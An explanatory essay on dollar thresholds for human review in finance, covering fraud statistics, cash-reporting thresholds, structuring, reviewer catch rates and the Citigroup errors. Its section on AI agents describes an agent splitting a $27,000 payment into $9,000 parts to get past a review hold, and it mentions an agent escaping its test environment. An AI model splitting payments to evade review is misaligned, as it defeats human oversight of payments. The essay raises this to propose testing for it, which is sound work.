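In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, a criminal tricks someone into sending money. According to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Faster Payments APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2024), claims above £85,000 made up 0.2% of UK claims in 2023 but 19% of the money lost. The 18 claims above £415,000 accounted for 4% of losses. Supporters of thresholds can point to this concentration of losses in a few large claims, but opponents can reply that claims of £85,000 or less accounted for the other 81% of losses and nearly all of the victims.

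The pattern also depends on the type of fraud. The case numbers and losses below are 2025 figures from UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade association, and the averages are calculated from them.

| Type of fraud | Cases | Losses | Average loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investment scams | 14,893 | £221.5 million | £14,900 |
| Remote banking fraud | 37,646 | £104.4 million | £2,800 |
| Purchase scams | About 176,000 | £118.1 million | £670 |
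| Lost and stolen cards | 449,189 | £109.8 million | £240 |
| Remote purchases with stolen card details | 3.2 million | £423.5 million | £130 |

Investment scams support the case for thresholds, since they made up 6% of authorised push payment (APP) cases but 38% of APP losses. But criminals took almost twice as much through remote card purchases, which averaged about £130 each, and reviewers would see hardly any of those under a £10,000 threshold.

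The money lost in small frauds does not justify reviewing small card purchases by hand. If a review costs £10 and reviewers catch 60% of errors, checking a £130 purchase saves money only when its chance of fraud is above about 13%. Those losses are a better argument for automatic controls than for a lower threshold.

A bank choosing a threshold also needs to know whether large payments are more likely to be fraudulent than small ones. Published totals give a rough answer, because

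fraud's share of value ÷ fraud's share of payments = average fraud ÷ average payment

If the average fraud is larger than the average payment, fraud is on the whole more common among larger payments. Open Banking (2026), the UK body that sets standards for payments started through third-party apps, puts fraud across the wider industry at 0.043% of payments in 2025 but 0.026% of their value. The average fraud, £266, was therefore about 60% of the average payment. For open banking payments, fraud made up 0.017% of payments and 0.035% of their value, so the average fraud, £785, was about twice the average payment. Open Banking attributes this to customers using these payments more for investments and transfers between accounts.

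The gap is wider in Brazil. In the central bank data that Zeimarani and colleagues used for their simulator, the average accepted fraud claim on Pix in 2025 was R$1,975, while the average transfer was R$414. Some of that gap may arise because victims don't bother to claim for small losses. But a threshold based on amount would probably work better on Pix than across UK payments as a whole.

An average doesn't show how unevenly money is distributed across transactions. Zeimarani and colleagues used official data to derive a distribution of Pix transfers between individuals, which implies that the mean is about five times the median. If frauds follow the same kind of distribution, a threshold set at the average fraud would miss about 82% of cases but still cover about 82% of the money. That is a very good result for a bank concerned only with the total lost, but a poor one if the bank cares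 how many customers it protects.

Other facts about a payment, such as which firm receives it, may predict its risk better than the amount does. The Payment Systems Regulator's consultation paper *Faster Payments APP scams* (2024) reports that payment firms outside the UK's 14 largest banking groups received just over 8% of payments on Faster Payments, the UK's instant-transfer system, in 2023, but 53% of the fraudulent ones. A payment to one of these firms was therefore about 12 times as likely to be fraudulent as a payment to a large bank, a difference that a bank looking only at the amount would miss.

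### When a small sum does great harm

A Payment Systems Regulator survey of more than 1,500 UK adults found that the most common authorised push payment scams are purchase scams of under £200. Almost one victim in five said the scam had left them anxious or depressed, and about a third had lost confidence in new payment methods. These figures suggest that a fraud can do harm beyond the sum stolen, but they combine losses of every size, so they don't show that losing £150 hurts as much as losing £15,000.

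The same sum also means more to some households than to others. Economists often assume that each halving of a person's wealth does about the same harm. On that assumption,

harm = log₂(savings before ÷ savings after)

One way to measure the harm of a loss is to count how many times it halves a household's savings. Losing $4,000 of $5,000 is about 2.3 halvings, while losing $40,000 of $1 million is only 0.06. By this measure, the smaller loss does almost 40 times as much harm, yet a $10,000 threshold would send only the larger one to a reviewer. The measure is crude because it ignores income, but any measure that gives more weight to losses by people with less money would shift the ranking in the same direction.

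An investment firm can judge the size of a transaction against a customer's wealth more easily than a payment firm can. Its questionnaire usually asks about the client's finances, so the firm can tell when a $4,000 sale would take most of her savings. A bank may see a $4,000 payment leave a current account without knowing whether the customer has $1,000 elsewhere or $1 million.

In lending, the harm from a wrong refusal can exceed the amount of the loan. Suppose a worker who earns $2,500 a month needs $1,200 to repair the car she drives to work. If the lender wrongly refuses her and she is out of work for two months as a result, she loses $5,000 in wages. A dollar threshold limits what the lender can lose on one unreviewed approval, but not what an applicant can lose through a refusal.

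### One fault in many small cases

A lender that makes 40,000 loans of $900 a year might reasonably leave them all to its model. Suppose each loan has a 0.5% chance of being a total loss because of a model error. The lender can then expect about 200 such losses a year, costing $180,000. If the errors are unrelated, the cost will be between about $155,000 and $205,000 in 19 years out of 20, which the lender can budget for.

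Now suppose the errors occur together, with a 0.5% chance each year of a fault that ruins all 40,000 loans. The expected loss is still $180,000 a year, and each loan still has a 0.5% chance of being wrong. But in a year when the fault appears, the lender loses $36 million, even though every loan is far below a $10,000 threshold.

The formula for reviewing a single case gives the same answer whether errors are unrelated or share a cause. At a 60% catch rate, reviewing one loan is worth 0.6 × 0.005 × $900, or $2.70, so a $12 review costs more than it saves. But when errors share a cause, a reviewer who finds one can prevent the rest. Suppose the lender reviews one loan in 100 at random, at a cost of $4,800 a year. If the fault occurs, the lender will on average make about 167 faulty loans before a reviewer spots the problem, and lose about $150,000 instead of $36 million. Since the fault has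 a 0.5% chance of occurring, the reviews prevent an expected loss of about $179,000 a year. If the errors are unrelated, the same 400 reviews prevent an expected loss of about $1,080.

This calculation favors review, because it assumes that the reviewers' chances of noticing the fault are independent and that the lender stops lending as soon as someone reports a problem. Even so, reviewing a few small cases can be well worthwhile when a model might repeat its mistakes.

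### Fifty years of inflation

US banks, casinos and money services businesses must report a customer's cash transactions to the government if they total more than $10,000 in a day. Nobody has to approve the transactions, so this is not human review, but the rule shows in unusual detail what happens when officials leave a dollar threshold unchanged for half a century.

When the Treasury set the $10,000 reporting threshold in 1972, it was more than a typical American household earned in a year, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Why Do 1970s Prices Dictate Anti-Money Laundering Rules?* The Government Accountability Office's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) puts the equivalent in 2023 prices at about $72,880. By then, inflation had cut the threshold's real value by 86% without any official deciding that smaller transactions deserved more attention.

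Financial institutions filed 20.9 million of these reports in fiscal year 2023, up from 12.9 million in 2002. GAO estimates that adjusting the threshold for inflation would have removed at least 90% of them in every year from 2014. Even a $20,000 threshold would have removed 65% in 2023, so about two thirds of the reports were for sums between $10,000 and $20,000. In an earlier review, GAO found the same percentage for banks in 2018.

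By those figures, if every cash transaction in 2023 had been half as large, only 35% as many would have exceeded $10,000. If prices double, the number of transactions above a fixed threshold can therefore almost triple. Suppose a payment firm's transfers follow the same pattern and it starts with five people doing 200 reviews a day. Once prices have doubled, it will have about 570 reviews a day and need 14 people.

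The cost of this reporting is uncertain. GAO calculated an average of about $3.40 per report, using estimates from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that collects the reports. Some banks and credit unions put the cost at $10 to $81, because several employees may have to check one report. At these rates, the 13.6 million reports for sums of $20,000 or less cost between about $46 million and $1.1 billion. The true total is probably well below $1.1 billion, because the higher figures came from interviews with a few institutions that wanted less work.

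Investigators never look at most of the reports. In 2023, law enforcement agencies opened less than 3% of those filed over the previous decade. The size of a transaction only weakly predicted whether they opened its report. They opened about 3.4% of the reports for sums over $50,000 and 2.2% of the rest. Most of the reports they opened were for $20,000 or less, because reports of small sums are so numerous.

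Raising the threshold would therefore remove millions of unread reports along with many that investigators use. In GAO's survey, which 60% of the agencies answered, an estimated 76% expected a higher threshold to hurt their ability to fight crime. GAO still recommended that FinCEN cut the number of unused reports, perhaps by raising the threshold or exempting more customers, and FinCEN agreed. IRS criminal investigators objected that a higher threshold would seriously harm their work.

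A firm that indexes its own review threshold avoids a slow rise in workload, but it has to update its software, retrain staff and tell customers about each new figure. At 3% inflation, a $10,000 threshold rises to $10,300 after a year and about $11,600 after five. A firm that updates the figure only every five years does this work less often, but the threshold's real value falls by up to 14% between updates.

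Consumer prices may also be the wrong index for a threshold. A firm's break-even loss rises with reviewers' wages and falls when errors become more common, and its threshold should move with that loss. Fraud can also change much faster than prices. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* reports that the number of fraudulent payments barely rose that year, so the average value of a fraudulent payment rose by about a quarter.

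The Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act, now before Congress, would partly correct this by raising the cash threshold to $30,000, less than half of GAO's inflation-adjusted figure, and indexing it every five years. A House committee approved the bill by 30 votes to 24, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2026), and govinfo's *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2026) dates the last action on it to 19 March 2026. Its sponsor, Rep. Loudermilk, says it would cut the compliance burden by 60% to 80%. A cut of that size is plausible for the number of cash reports, since even a $20,000 threshold would have removed 65% of them.

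The Treasury could also act by itself. In July, FinCEN's director said that officials might raise the thresholds, although a related rule proposal had not included an increase (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties to raise AML*). In September, the Treasury Secretary told Congress that the department was working on increases that would also give banks credit for how long they had known a customer. The threshold was then still $10,000, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*. Under that plan, a $15,000 deposit from a long-standing customer could count as less suspicious than the same deposit from a new customer, so the amount would no longer be the only test.

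From March to September 2026, FinCEN lowered the reporting threshold for cash transactions to $1,000 for money services businesses in listed areas near the Mexican border (PolicyRisk). Blankenship (2026), in *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions at Border Money Services*, reported on 8 September that FinCEN was requiring these reports from certain businesses in Texas and New Mexico. FinCEN's thresholds therefore differ by a factor of ten, depending on where it expects crime.

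### Getting below the threshold

Under a $10,000 threshold, a reviewer looks at a single payment of $27,000 but not at three payments of $9,000 to the same person. Splitting the payment takes the customer a few extra minutes and may add two fees.

US cash rules have dealt with this problem since 1987, when the Treasury told institutions to add together the transactions a person makes in one day. A bank must therefore report three cash deposits of $9,000 that a customer makes on the same day. If the customer spreads them over three days, the bank must report them only if it suspects that the customer is trying to avoid a report. Splitting deposits for that purpose, which US law calls structuring, is a federal crime.

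Banks and other institutions filed more than 500,000 reports of suspected structuring in 2023, according to GAO, or about one for every 40 ordinary cash reports. This is an imperfect count of how often customers split transactions, because some of the suspicions are wrong and banks miss the customers who split their money well. Customers who split transactions aren't always hiding a crime. Many of the bank and credit union representatives GAO interviewed said that some customers cancel a large transaction or break it up when staff ask for personal details.

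Splitting is also common in large scams. The UK's 411 APP scams above £85,000 in 2023 cost victims £72 million, an average of £175,000 each. The Payment Systems Regulator found that almost all of them consisted of several smaller payments, and concluded that this made limits on single transactions less effective. A criminal could collect £175,000 in 18 payments of about £9,700, all below a £10,000 threshold.

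Small payments can add up to a large total even when the criminal isn't trying to avoid a threshold. In an investment scam, the victim may start with £2,000, see invented profits on a website and send more each week. Whatever the criminal's motive, no single payment looks large to a reviewer.

Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026) covers the UK rules that make banks refund victims. It found some evidence that the number of payments per scam rose in 2025, as fraudsters asked for several small sums instead of one large one. Some firms told the evaluators that they were moving away from simple value thresholds and now choose which payments to interrupt by scam type and customer risk as well as amount. The value of scams sent through Faster Payments fell by about 21% after the refund rules began in October 2024, but firms changed many controls in that period,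 so the fall is not evidence that dropping thresholds works.

Thieves may divide the money again after they receive it. In a Brazilian case that Zeimarani and colleagues describe, criminals took R$863,000 from five victims. They moved it through four first-layer accounts, a central account and then about 20 others, all in under five hours. A bank that reviews only large payments may catch the money as it leaves a victim's account but miss it later, when it moves in smaller amounts.

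### How researchers detect splitting

Researchers can't see when a customer would have made a single $27,000 payment instead of several smaller ones, so they look for splitting in the overall pattern of payments. Without a threshold, the number of payments usually falls smoothly as the amount rises. If people are avoiding a $10,000 threshold, there will be fewer payments than expected above it and an excess just below it, which economists call bunching.

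To measure it, a researcher sorts payments by size into narrow bands and fits a smooth curve to the counts in the bands well away from the threshold. She then uses the curve to predict the counts near the threshold and compares them with the actual ones. In the invented example below, each band should hold 10% fewer payments than the one before.

| Amount | Payments predicted | Payments observed | Difference |
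| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $9,000–$9,499 | 656 | 656 | 0 |
| $9,500–$9,999 | 590 | 890 | +300 |
| $10,000–$10,499 | 531 | 331 | −200 |
| $10,500–$10,999 | 478 | 378 | −100 |

The 300 extra payments below the threshold match the 300 missing ones just above it. This suggests that people reduced their payments slightly, for example from $10,200 to $9,900. Splitting would create more extra payments than missing ones, because it replaces each large payment with at least two small ones. If 100 customers each split $27,000 into three payments of $9,000, there would be 300 extra payments at $9,000 and only 100 missing at $27,000.

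An unusually large number of payments just below a threshold can have innocent causes. Shops often set prices like $9,995, and people often choose round sums such as $9,500. A stronger test is whether the cluster moves when the threshold does. For example, if US lenders had been keeping loans small to avoid home appraisals, a cluster just below $250,000 should have shrunk after the threshold rose to $400,000 in 2019, and a new one should have appeared just below $400,000. Berg, Puri and Rocholl used the same kind of evidence to show that loan officers adapted to a new credit-score cut-off.

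Checking for bunching also misses people who split a payment into varied amounts. Someone who sends $27,000 as payments of $6,200, $9,100, $4,700 and $7,000 adds almost nothing to any one size band. A bank can find those payments only by linking them to the same sender or recipient, for example by setting a limit on the total over several days.

### What AI agents might do

An AI agent could split payments without trying to deceive anyone. Suppose a company tells its agent to pay a $27,000 invoice by the end of the day, but the payment system holds anything of $10,000 or more for a reviewer who has gone home. The agent may notice that smaller payments go through and send three of $9,000, completing its task but bypassing the review. An agent can also easily try many combinations of amounts and accounts, which a person would soon find tedious.

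That is a reason for concern, but it isn't evidence that agents behave this way. The US structuring reports and UK scam figures don't separate payments made by agents from those made by people, so they can't be used to measure how often agents split payments. The OpenAI agent that escaped its test environment in July 2026 showed that an agent can get around a restriction, but it was not handling payments. Some splitting is also legitimate, such as when a supplier asks for a deposit and two instalments.

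Before letting its own agent handle real money, a bank could test it by asking it to pay a $27,000 invoice 200 times in a simulation that holds large payments for review, and another 200 times in one that doesn't. If the agent splits the invoice in 30 of the first 200 runs and none of the second, the threshold is almost certainly the cause. If it never splits the invoice in the first 200, the bank can be 95% confident that the true rate under those conditions is below about 1.5%. At that rate, an agent that pays 10,000 large invoices a year could still split up to 150 of them. The bank would also need to record the original instruction to pay $27,000, because three $9,000 payments would look normal in a log.

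## Do human reviewers catch the mistakes of AI systems?

Human review of a $200,000 payment protects nobody if the reviewer doesn't notice that the account number is wrong. Researchers rarely measure the catch rate, q, the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers catch, directly because they would need to know which recommendations were wrong. Most instead compare results with and without a reviewer, which combines the effect of the errors reviewers correct with that of the good recommendations they wrongly change.

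Let r be the share of correct recommendations that reviewers wrongly change. Review leaves fewer errors only if

q × p > r × (1 − p)

If 2% of an AI system's recommendations are wrong and reviewers catch 60% of those errors, they create about as many errors as they fix when they wrongly overturn one in 80 of the correct recommendations. A more accurate model makes it harder for reviewers to reduce the total number of errors, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct recommendations to overturn.

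Automation bias lowers q because reviewers let errors through. Algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment, raises r. Experiments in finance have found signs of both.

### Loan officers and credit models

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) found in *Machine + Man* that lenders who could easily adjust a model's advice did better than lenders who mostly had to follow it. They studied 428 companies that sell goods on credit and subscribe to a credit-scoring service, with an average of over 7,000 customers each. For each customer, a neural network estimated the chance of on-time payment and recommended a credit limit. In November 2018 the researchers gave a randomly chosen half of the companies a slider for raising or lowering that limit, and told staff to use it when they had expertise or private information about a customer.

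Over the next two months, payment defaults fell by 13% more at the companies with the slider than at the others. A default here meant a bill up to 30 days past due, so the companies may have collected much of this money later. They didn't lend more or less in total. Staff made many small cuts and a few large increases, and generally chose well in moving credit towards customers whom the model had rated as less safe.

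Nearly all of the improvement came from private companies with no social media accounts, about which the model had little information. The slider made no detectable difference for publicly listed customers or for private ones that used social media. Staff were useful where they had information that the model lacked, perhaps from visiting a customer or talking to its owner.

The experiment is limited as evidence about review. Many companies without the slider could also depart from the model's advice, so the experiment compared more discretion with less. It lasted only two months, and one of the researchers sat on the scoring company's advisory board. Costello and colleagues reported the same overall improvement in the version published in 2020.

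*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) describes an experiment in which a large car lender randomly assigned loan applications to either its human underwriters or an algorithm. In a sample of 140,000 applications, which Jansen and colleagues first described in 2020, the algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate than the underwriters' loans. The underwriters did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but worse on riskier and more complex ones.

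That result counts against risk-based triggers, which would send exactly those cases to people. Researchers at HIIG, a German research institute, argue from a case study that human judgment is indispensable in ambiguous credit decisions, but unlike Jansen and colleagues, they did not compare loan outcomes in a randomised experiment. However, the car lender's underwriters did all the underwriting themselves rather than reviewing an algorithm's recommendations. The experiment therefore gives no value for q, though it does show that cases that are hard for a model can be even harder for a person.

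Many lenders have kept their underwriters anyway. Khoei finds in *When Models Fail* that the use of automated underwriting for car loans varies widely between lenders, and even within them.

The study that most closely matches everyday review in lending comes from China. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied a company whose loans to small businesses are typically several hundred thousand yuan (tens of thousands of dollars). According to slides on the study, *The Value of Man in AI and Man*, loan officers made all the decisions until 2020 and an AI model made them from 2021. Since mid-2023, officers have seen the model's recommendation and made the decision themselves.

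Chen and colleagues found that officers added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when they used more "soft" information, meaning facts that don't fit neatly into a data field. *AI-assisted Lending*, a discussion of the study, gives examples from the officers' written comments, such as a borrower's family support, business prospects or reasons for a lawsuit. The finding agrees with the slider experiment, which took place in a different country and used a more recent model. But the company didn't assign soft information at random, so borrowers who prompted long comments may have differed in other ways too.

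### Investment advice

No published study appears to measure how often people who review AI investment advice catch its mistakes. The closest is *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), a study with a large German savings bank. In September 2021, 27 of its bankers judged whether customers should invest in personal loans from a lending website. The researchers had trained a model on about a million past loans, and it predicted defaults correctly 73% of the time.

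Each banker judged ten loans twice, once alone and once after seeing the model's estimate of the risk. The researchers chose two answers at random and paid €10 for each correct one. Of the bankers' 270 final recommendations, 30% differed from the model's. They were right three percentage points less often than the model, a difference that could be due to chance.

Those two figures allow a rough estimate of how many errors the bankers caught. Each recommendation was either to invest or not to invest, so whenever a banker and the model disagreed, exactly one of them was right. If bankers changed 30% of the recommendations and lost three percentage points of accuracy, they corrected about 13.5% of all recommendations and made about 16.5% wrong, which is roughly 36 corrections and 45 new mistakes.

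If the model was wrong on 30% of the loans, as it was on three of the ten that the bank later showed to customers, then the bankers fixed about 45% of its errors and changed about 24% of its correct recommendations to wrong ones. At that error rate, the errors they fixed and the errors they created nearly cancel out. If the model were wrong only 2% of the time and the bankers behaved in the same way, they would fix nine errors in 1,000 cases and create about 235. They would presumably override a better model less often, but to break even they would have to make fewer than 1% of its correct recommendations wrong.

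The estimate is too rough for a bank to use in setting a threshold. The bankers saw the model's risk rating but not its recommendation, so some of them may not have known that they were disagreeing with it. They also had the same seven facts about each loan as the model, such as its size and the borrower's income, whereas an adviser who has known a client for ten years has much more to add.

In the second half of the study, the bank's customers received advice on ten loans. They followed it more closely when told that a banker had worked on it with an AI than when told that it came from an AI alone, especially for riskier loans. A follow-up online experiment suggested that they did so because they found a human adviser reassuring, rather than because they expected better advice.

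Customers earned more as a result, because the advice was mostly good. But the same effect would make bad advice more harmful. A supervisor who approves an unsuitable portfolio without improving it may still make the client more likely to buy it.

### Biased recommendations

Legislators often count on human reviewers to stop an AI from discriminating. In the summer of 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether reviewers do this, with 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from banking and half from human resources (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

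The applicants were 528 members of the public who had earlier done timed arithmetic and played a lending game. In the game, each received a sum of money that tripled in value and then chose how much to repay. The bankers saw 12 pairs of applicants, picked one from each pair to lend to, and earned whatever one of their chosen applicants had repaid. The human resources staff picked applicants for a job in the same way, but their pay depended on the arithmetic results.

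One group decided without AI, a second had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from an AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told the second and third groups which AI they had and showed them how much weight it gave each characteristic.

Participants followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they tended to favour women. With the discriminatory AI, they favoured men and discriminated against Italians. The fair AI removed the gender bias but did not reduce the nationality bias. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's policy-design team, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

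Yet participants often didn't follow the AI. When it gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by following the AI every time. Those who had said beforehand that they preferred men, or Germans, tended to pick them with or without an AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the main problem as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. A reviewer can ignore much of an AI's good advice and still adopt some of its bias, and a small bias in the same direction over thousands of applications changes who gets a loan.

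The test was easier than real work in that loan officers rarely get a notice that their software penalises women. But it was harder in that bankers who rejected the discriminatory AI's advice could expect to lose money, since the AI predicted repayment better than they did. They also had to choose one applicant from each pair, so they couldn't refuse both or ask for another document.

Studies outside finance find clearer cases of automation bias. Yang and colleagues cite one in which recruiters who had a very accurate AI stopped paying attention and judged CVs less well. In another, explanations of the AI's predictions led people to adjust their answers too far and perform worse. Yang and colleagues also cite studies in which doctors and judges gave good algorithmic advice too little weight. The research as a whole doesn't support any single value of q that a bank could use.

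### Why fraud teams rarely know their catch rate

Fraud analysts make far more decisions than loan officers, but their accuracy is hard to measure because when an analyst declines a purchase, nobody finds out whether it was fraudulent. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a general obstacle to measuring how well people and models work together.

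Suppose a shop's fraud model sends 500 purchases to analysts, who approve 400 and decline 100. Eight of the approved purchases turn out to be fraudulent, but the shop's records don't show how many of the declined ones were. If 72 were, the analysts caught 72 of 80 frauds, or 90%. If only 12 were, they caught 12 of 20, or 60%, and declined 88 legitimate purchases.

The shop could estimate how many of its declines were right by approving a few of the declined purchases at random. If it approved 20 of the 100 and 14 proved fraudulent, it could estimate that about 70 of the 100 declines were right. It would have to pay for those 14 frauds, so the method suits small purchases much better than $50,000 transfers. For large transfers, planting invented cases in the review queue is safer.

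Leitão and colleagues also point out that analysts usually see only the cases that are hardest for the model, perhaps 5% of the total. The analysts' catch rate on these doubtful purchases may not hold for the large supplier payments that a dollar threshold would select, nearly all of which are genuine.

### From scores to written recommendations

Most of these experiments used models that are simple by current standards. The slider experiment ran in 2018 and 2019, the car-loan study first appeared in 2020, and the German bankers used a model based on seven facts about a loan. Even in 2023, the Joint Research Centre's AI was a set of decision trees that graded applicants.

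Banks now also use language models to write up the case for a loan. The FSB reported in June 2026 that banks were still more cautious about using AI for core financial decisions involving customers than for operations and risk management. No published experiment appears to measure how many errors finance staff catch in a language model's recommendations.

The older results could overstate or understate how well reviewers catch a language model's mistakes. A loan officer who sees only a score of 62 has to find her own reasons for accepting or rejecting it. A language model also gives her reasons, and a fluent paragraph about healthy cash flow may discourage her from opening the bank statements. But she can check a written claim that revenue rose by 12% against the accounts, which she can't do with a bare score.

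Language models may also reduce the advantage that people had in the slider experiment. Staff did better than the model for customers with little data, and part of what they knew was in emails and notes that the model couldn't use. A language model that reads those notes has some of the same information, so the reviewer would have to add something that nobody has written down, such as what she saw when she visited the warehouse.

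### Two expensive approvals at Citigroup

Supporters of dollar thresholds may expect people to be more careful with large sums. The lending studies don't give catch rates by loan size, but in two mistakes at Citigroup, neither involving AI, people approved enormous sums by accident.

On 2 May 2022, a trader in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the FCA, Britain's financial markets regulator, the trader typed the value into the field for the number of units, creating a $444 billion order. A window appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode every warning that the system allowed traders to override.

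Automatic blocks stopped $248 billion of the order. The trader then clicked "OK" to confirm the rest in a second window, which showed its total value of about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount. The system blocked another $7 billion, and the remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm designed to sell the shares gradually over the day. Further controls suspended most of these orders. Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares in the 14 minutes before the trader noticed and cancelled the rest, and it lost $48 million. A broad index of European shares briefly fell by just over 4% during that time.

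The staff responsible for monitoring orders also failed to act in time. One monitoring team was on leave, and the team covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts about large orders. Another team did not email a warning until about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises large British banks and investment firms, adds in its *Final Notice* (2024) that 65 of the 711 warnings were blocks that no trader could override, and that they appeared in the same list as the rest. Citigroup's New York desk had an absolute limit on the total value of a basket, which would have stopped the entire order, but the London desk had none. The two regulators fined the firm £61.6 million in all. Germany's regulator fined its European arm nearly €13 million over the same error, according to Zawya's *Citigroup fined $14mln in Germany for regulatory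 lapses*.

A fixed threshold would have worked very well here if it had blocked the order automatically. Asking a person to confirm the order worked badly, partly because the window made the most important fact hard to find. A single line comparing the order with the desk's usual basket would have been much clearer than 711 separate warnings. After a smaller loss in 2018, Citigroup's own review had recommended ranking alerts by size.

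The trader in 2022 was checking their own work, but three people were involved in the earlier case. Citibank handled payments on a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. In August 2020 it meant to send the lenders $7.8 million in interest, according to S&P Global, but it also repaid the whole principal with its own money. Ten investment firms kept more than $500 million of the principal.

Armstrong Teasdale's *Multimillion-Dollar Mistake* describes the bank's "six-eye" procedure, in which a "maker" enters the payment, a "checker" verifies it and an "approver" does a final review. None of the three saw the error. Cadwalader's *When Six Eyes Just Aren't Enough* explains that the bank's software sent any payment out automatically unless staff changed a default setting, which they hadn't done properly for the principal. Staff discovered the mistake the next day.

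A second check adds very little when colleagues misunderstand the same software. The approver would have learned more by comparing the outgoing amount with the $7.8 million the bank meant to pay than by rechecking the settings.

The judges who later heard the dispute disagreed about how obvious the mistake was. In 2021 the trial court in *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* ruled that the lenders could keep the money. The payments matched Revlon's debt to the penny, and the court found that the lenders had no reason to suspect an error. The appeal court overturned the ruling in September 2022, partly because it thought the circumstances should have made the lenders suspicious, as Mayer Brown's *2nd Circ. Gives Citi Win In $500M Revlon Wire Transfer Fight* (2022) reports. Citibank settled with all ten lenders in December, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire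 Transfers*.

Any plausible dollar threshold would have selected both transactions for review, so the failures were in the review itself rather than in the selection. But we can't estimate from these cases how often approvals fail. Both became public because the checks didn't work, and banks don't publish records of the large payments that an approver stopped in time.

### When overrides help

Reviewers need permission to act on what they know. Before the slider experiment, some of the companies required staff to follow the recommended credit limit, and others allowed exceptions only with a senior manager's approval. The slider changed the limit on the official credit report, so staff could depart from the model and still have the right paperwork. In the first month, 99% of the companies that received it moved noticeably further from the model's advice. Their staff apparently already had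 views about customers but no easy way to act on them.

Letting reviewers override the AI does harm when they want something other than a correct decision. Among customers whom several suppliers were competing for, those of the slider companies had worse payment records than those of the other companies. The slider companies' total orders also grew much faster, so their staff may have knowingly offered risky credit to win sales. That might be good business, but it doesn't correct errors, and a firm that counts such overrides as caught mistakes will overestimate q.

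The other two lending studies had similar results. In the car-loan experiment, the gap between people and the algorithm was wider at the cut-offs where underwriters' interests were most likely to conflict with the lender's. Chen and colleagues also found that loan officers added less profit when such conflicts were stronger. A lender that pays its reviewers by the volume of loans they approve should therefore expect little benefit from their overrides.

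Instructions can help too. In a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when the researchers encouraged them to question the AI's recommendations, according to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). But encouraging doubt could also raise r. Such encouragement is most useful to a reviewer who can test her doubts, for example by phoning the applicant's employer.

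Feedback is harder to provide. After the Joint Research Centre's experiment, Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 participants, who complained that they seldom learned whether they or the AI had been right. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. They put their employer's interests ahead of their own idea of fairness when the two conflicted, so a reviewer is unlikely to stop a discriminatory system that she believes her managers want.

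A lender can give its officers some of this feedback from its own records. Suppose an officer approves 50 loans that the model recommended refusing, each with an estimated 20% chance of default. If those estimates are right, about ten will default. If only four do, she probably knows something that the model doesn't take into account, since she would have about a 2% chance of doing that well by luck. If 15 do, the lender should ask her why she approved them.

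When a loan officer refuses a loan, the lender cannot observe whether the borrower would have repaid. The lender could make a small random share of the refused loans anyway and track how many borrowers repay. Without this check, an officer may turn down good applicants for years while her repayment figures look excellent.

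## How review queues and deadlines work

A fraud analyst can't stop a wrong payment if the deadline passes while it is still in her queue. Deadlines range from seconds for some payments to a month for some loans, and the rules differ on what happens when a deadline passes.

### Deadlines in payments, lending and advice

An EU instant transfer must reach the recipient's account within ten seconds, at any hour, according to the European Parliament's *Ensuring euro money transfers arrive within ten seconds*. No analyst can review a payment in that time. When banks checked each transfer against the EU's sanctions lists, their software flagged a very large number, most of them legitimate. The banks rejected the flagged transfers because staff couldn't review them in time.

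The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024) deals with the problem by moving checks ahead of the payment. Banks now compare their own customers with the sanctions lists at least once a day instead of screening every transfer. They must also check that the payee's name matches the account before the payer authorises the transfer. Customers can cap their instant transfers per payment or per day, but they can also raise the cap immediately, and a scammer on the phone could talk a victim into doing so. Brazil, by contrast, makes customers wait 24 hours for a higher night-time limit.

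Another EU reform may create time for review after the money arrives. Under the agreement described in the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, the recipient's bank will have to freeze any transaction it finds suspicious. Garg (2026) reported in April that lawmakers had published the final texts but had not yet formally approved them.

British banks can take much longer over a suspicious payment. Under the rules explained in the FCA's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), a bank may delay a payment until the end of the fourth business day after receiving the order, but only if it establishes reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer by the end of the next business day. If a payment waits in the review queue for two business days before anyone looks at it, the bank has lost the right to delay it.

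The FCA adds that an unusual payment is not necessarily suspicious. A large amount is therefore a reason to make inquiries, but a British bank can't hold a payment for four days just because it exceeds $10,000. The bank may use the delay only to contact the payer or others, such as the police, and must make the payment as soon as it establishes that it should. It owes the customer any interest and charges that the delay causes, such as a late fee on a credit card, but not wider losses, such as a missed investment.

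According to Zeimarani and colleagues, a bank may hold a suspicious Pix payment for 30 minutes during the day and 60 minutes at night. The payment settles if nobody refuses it by then.

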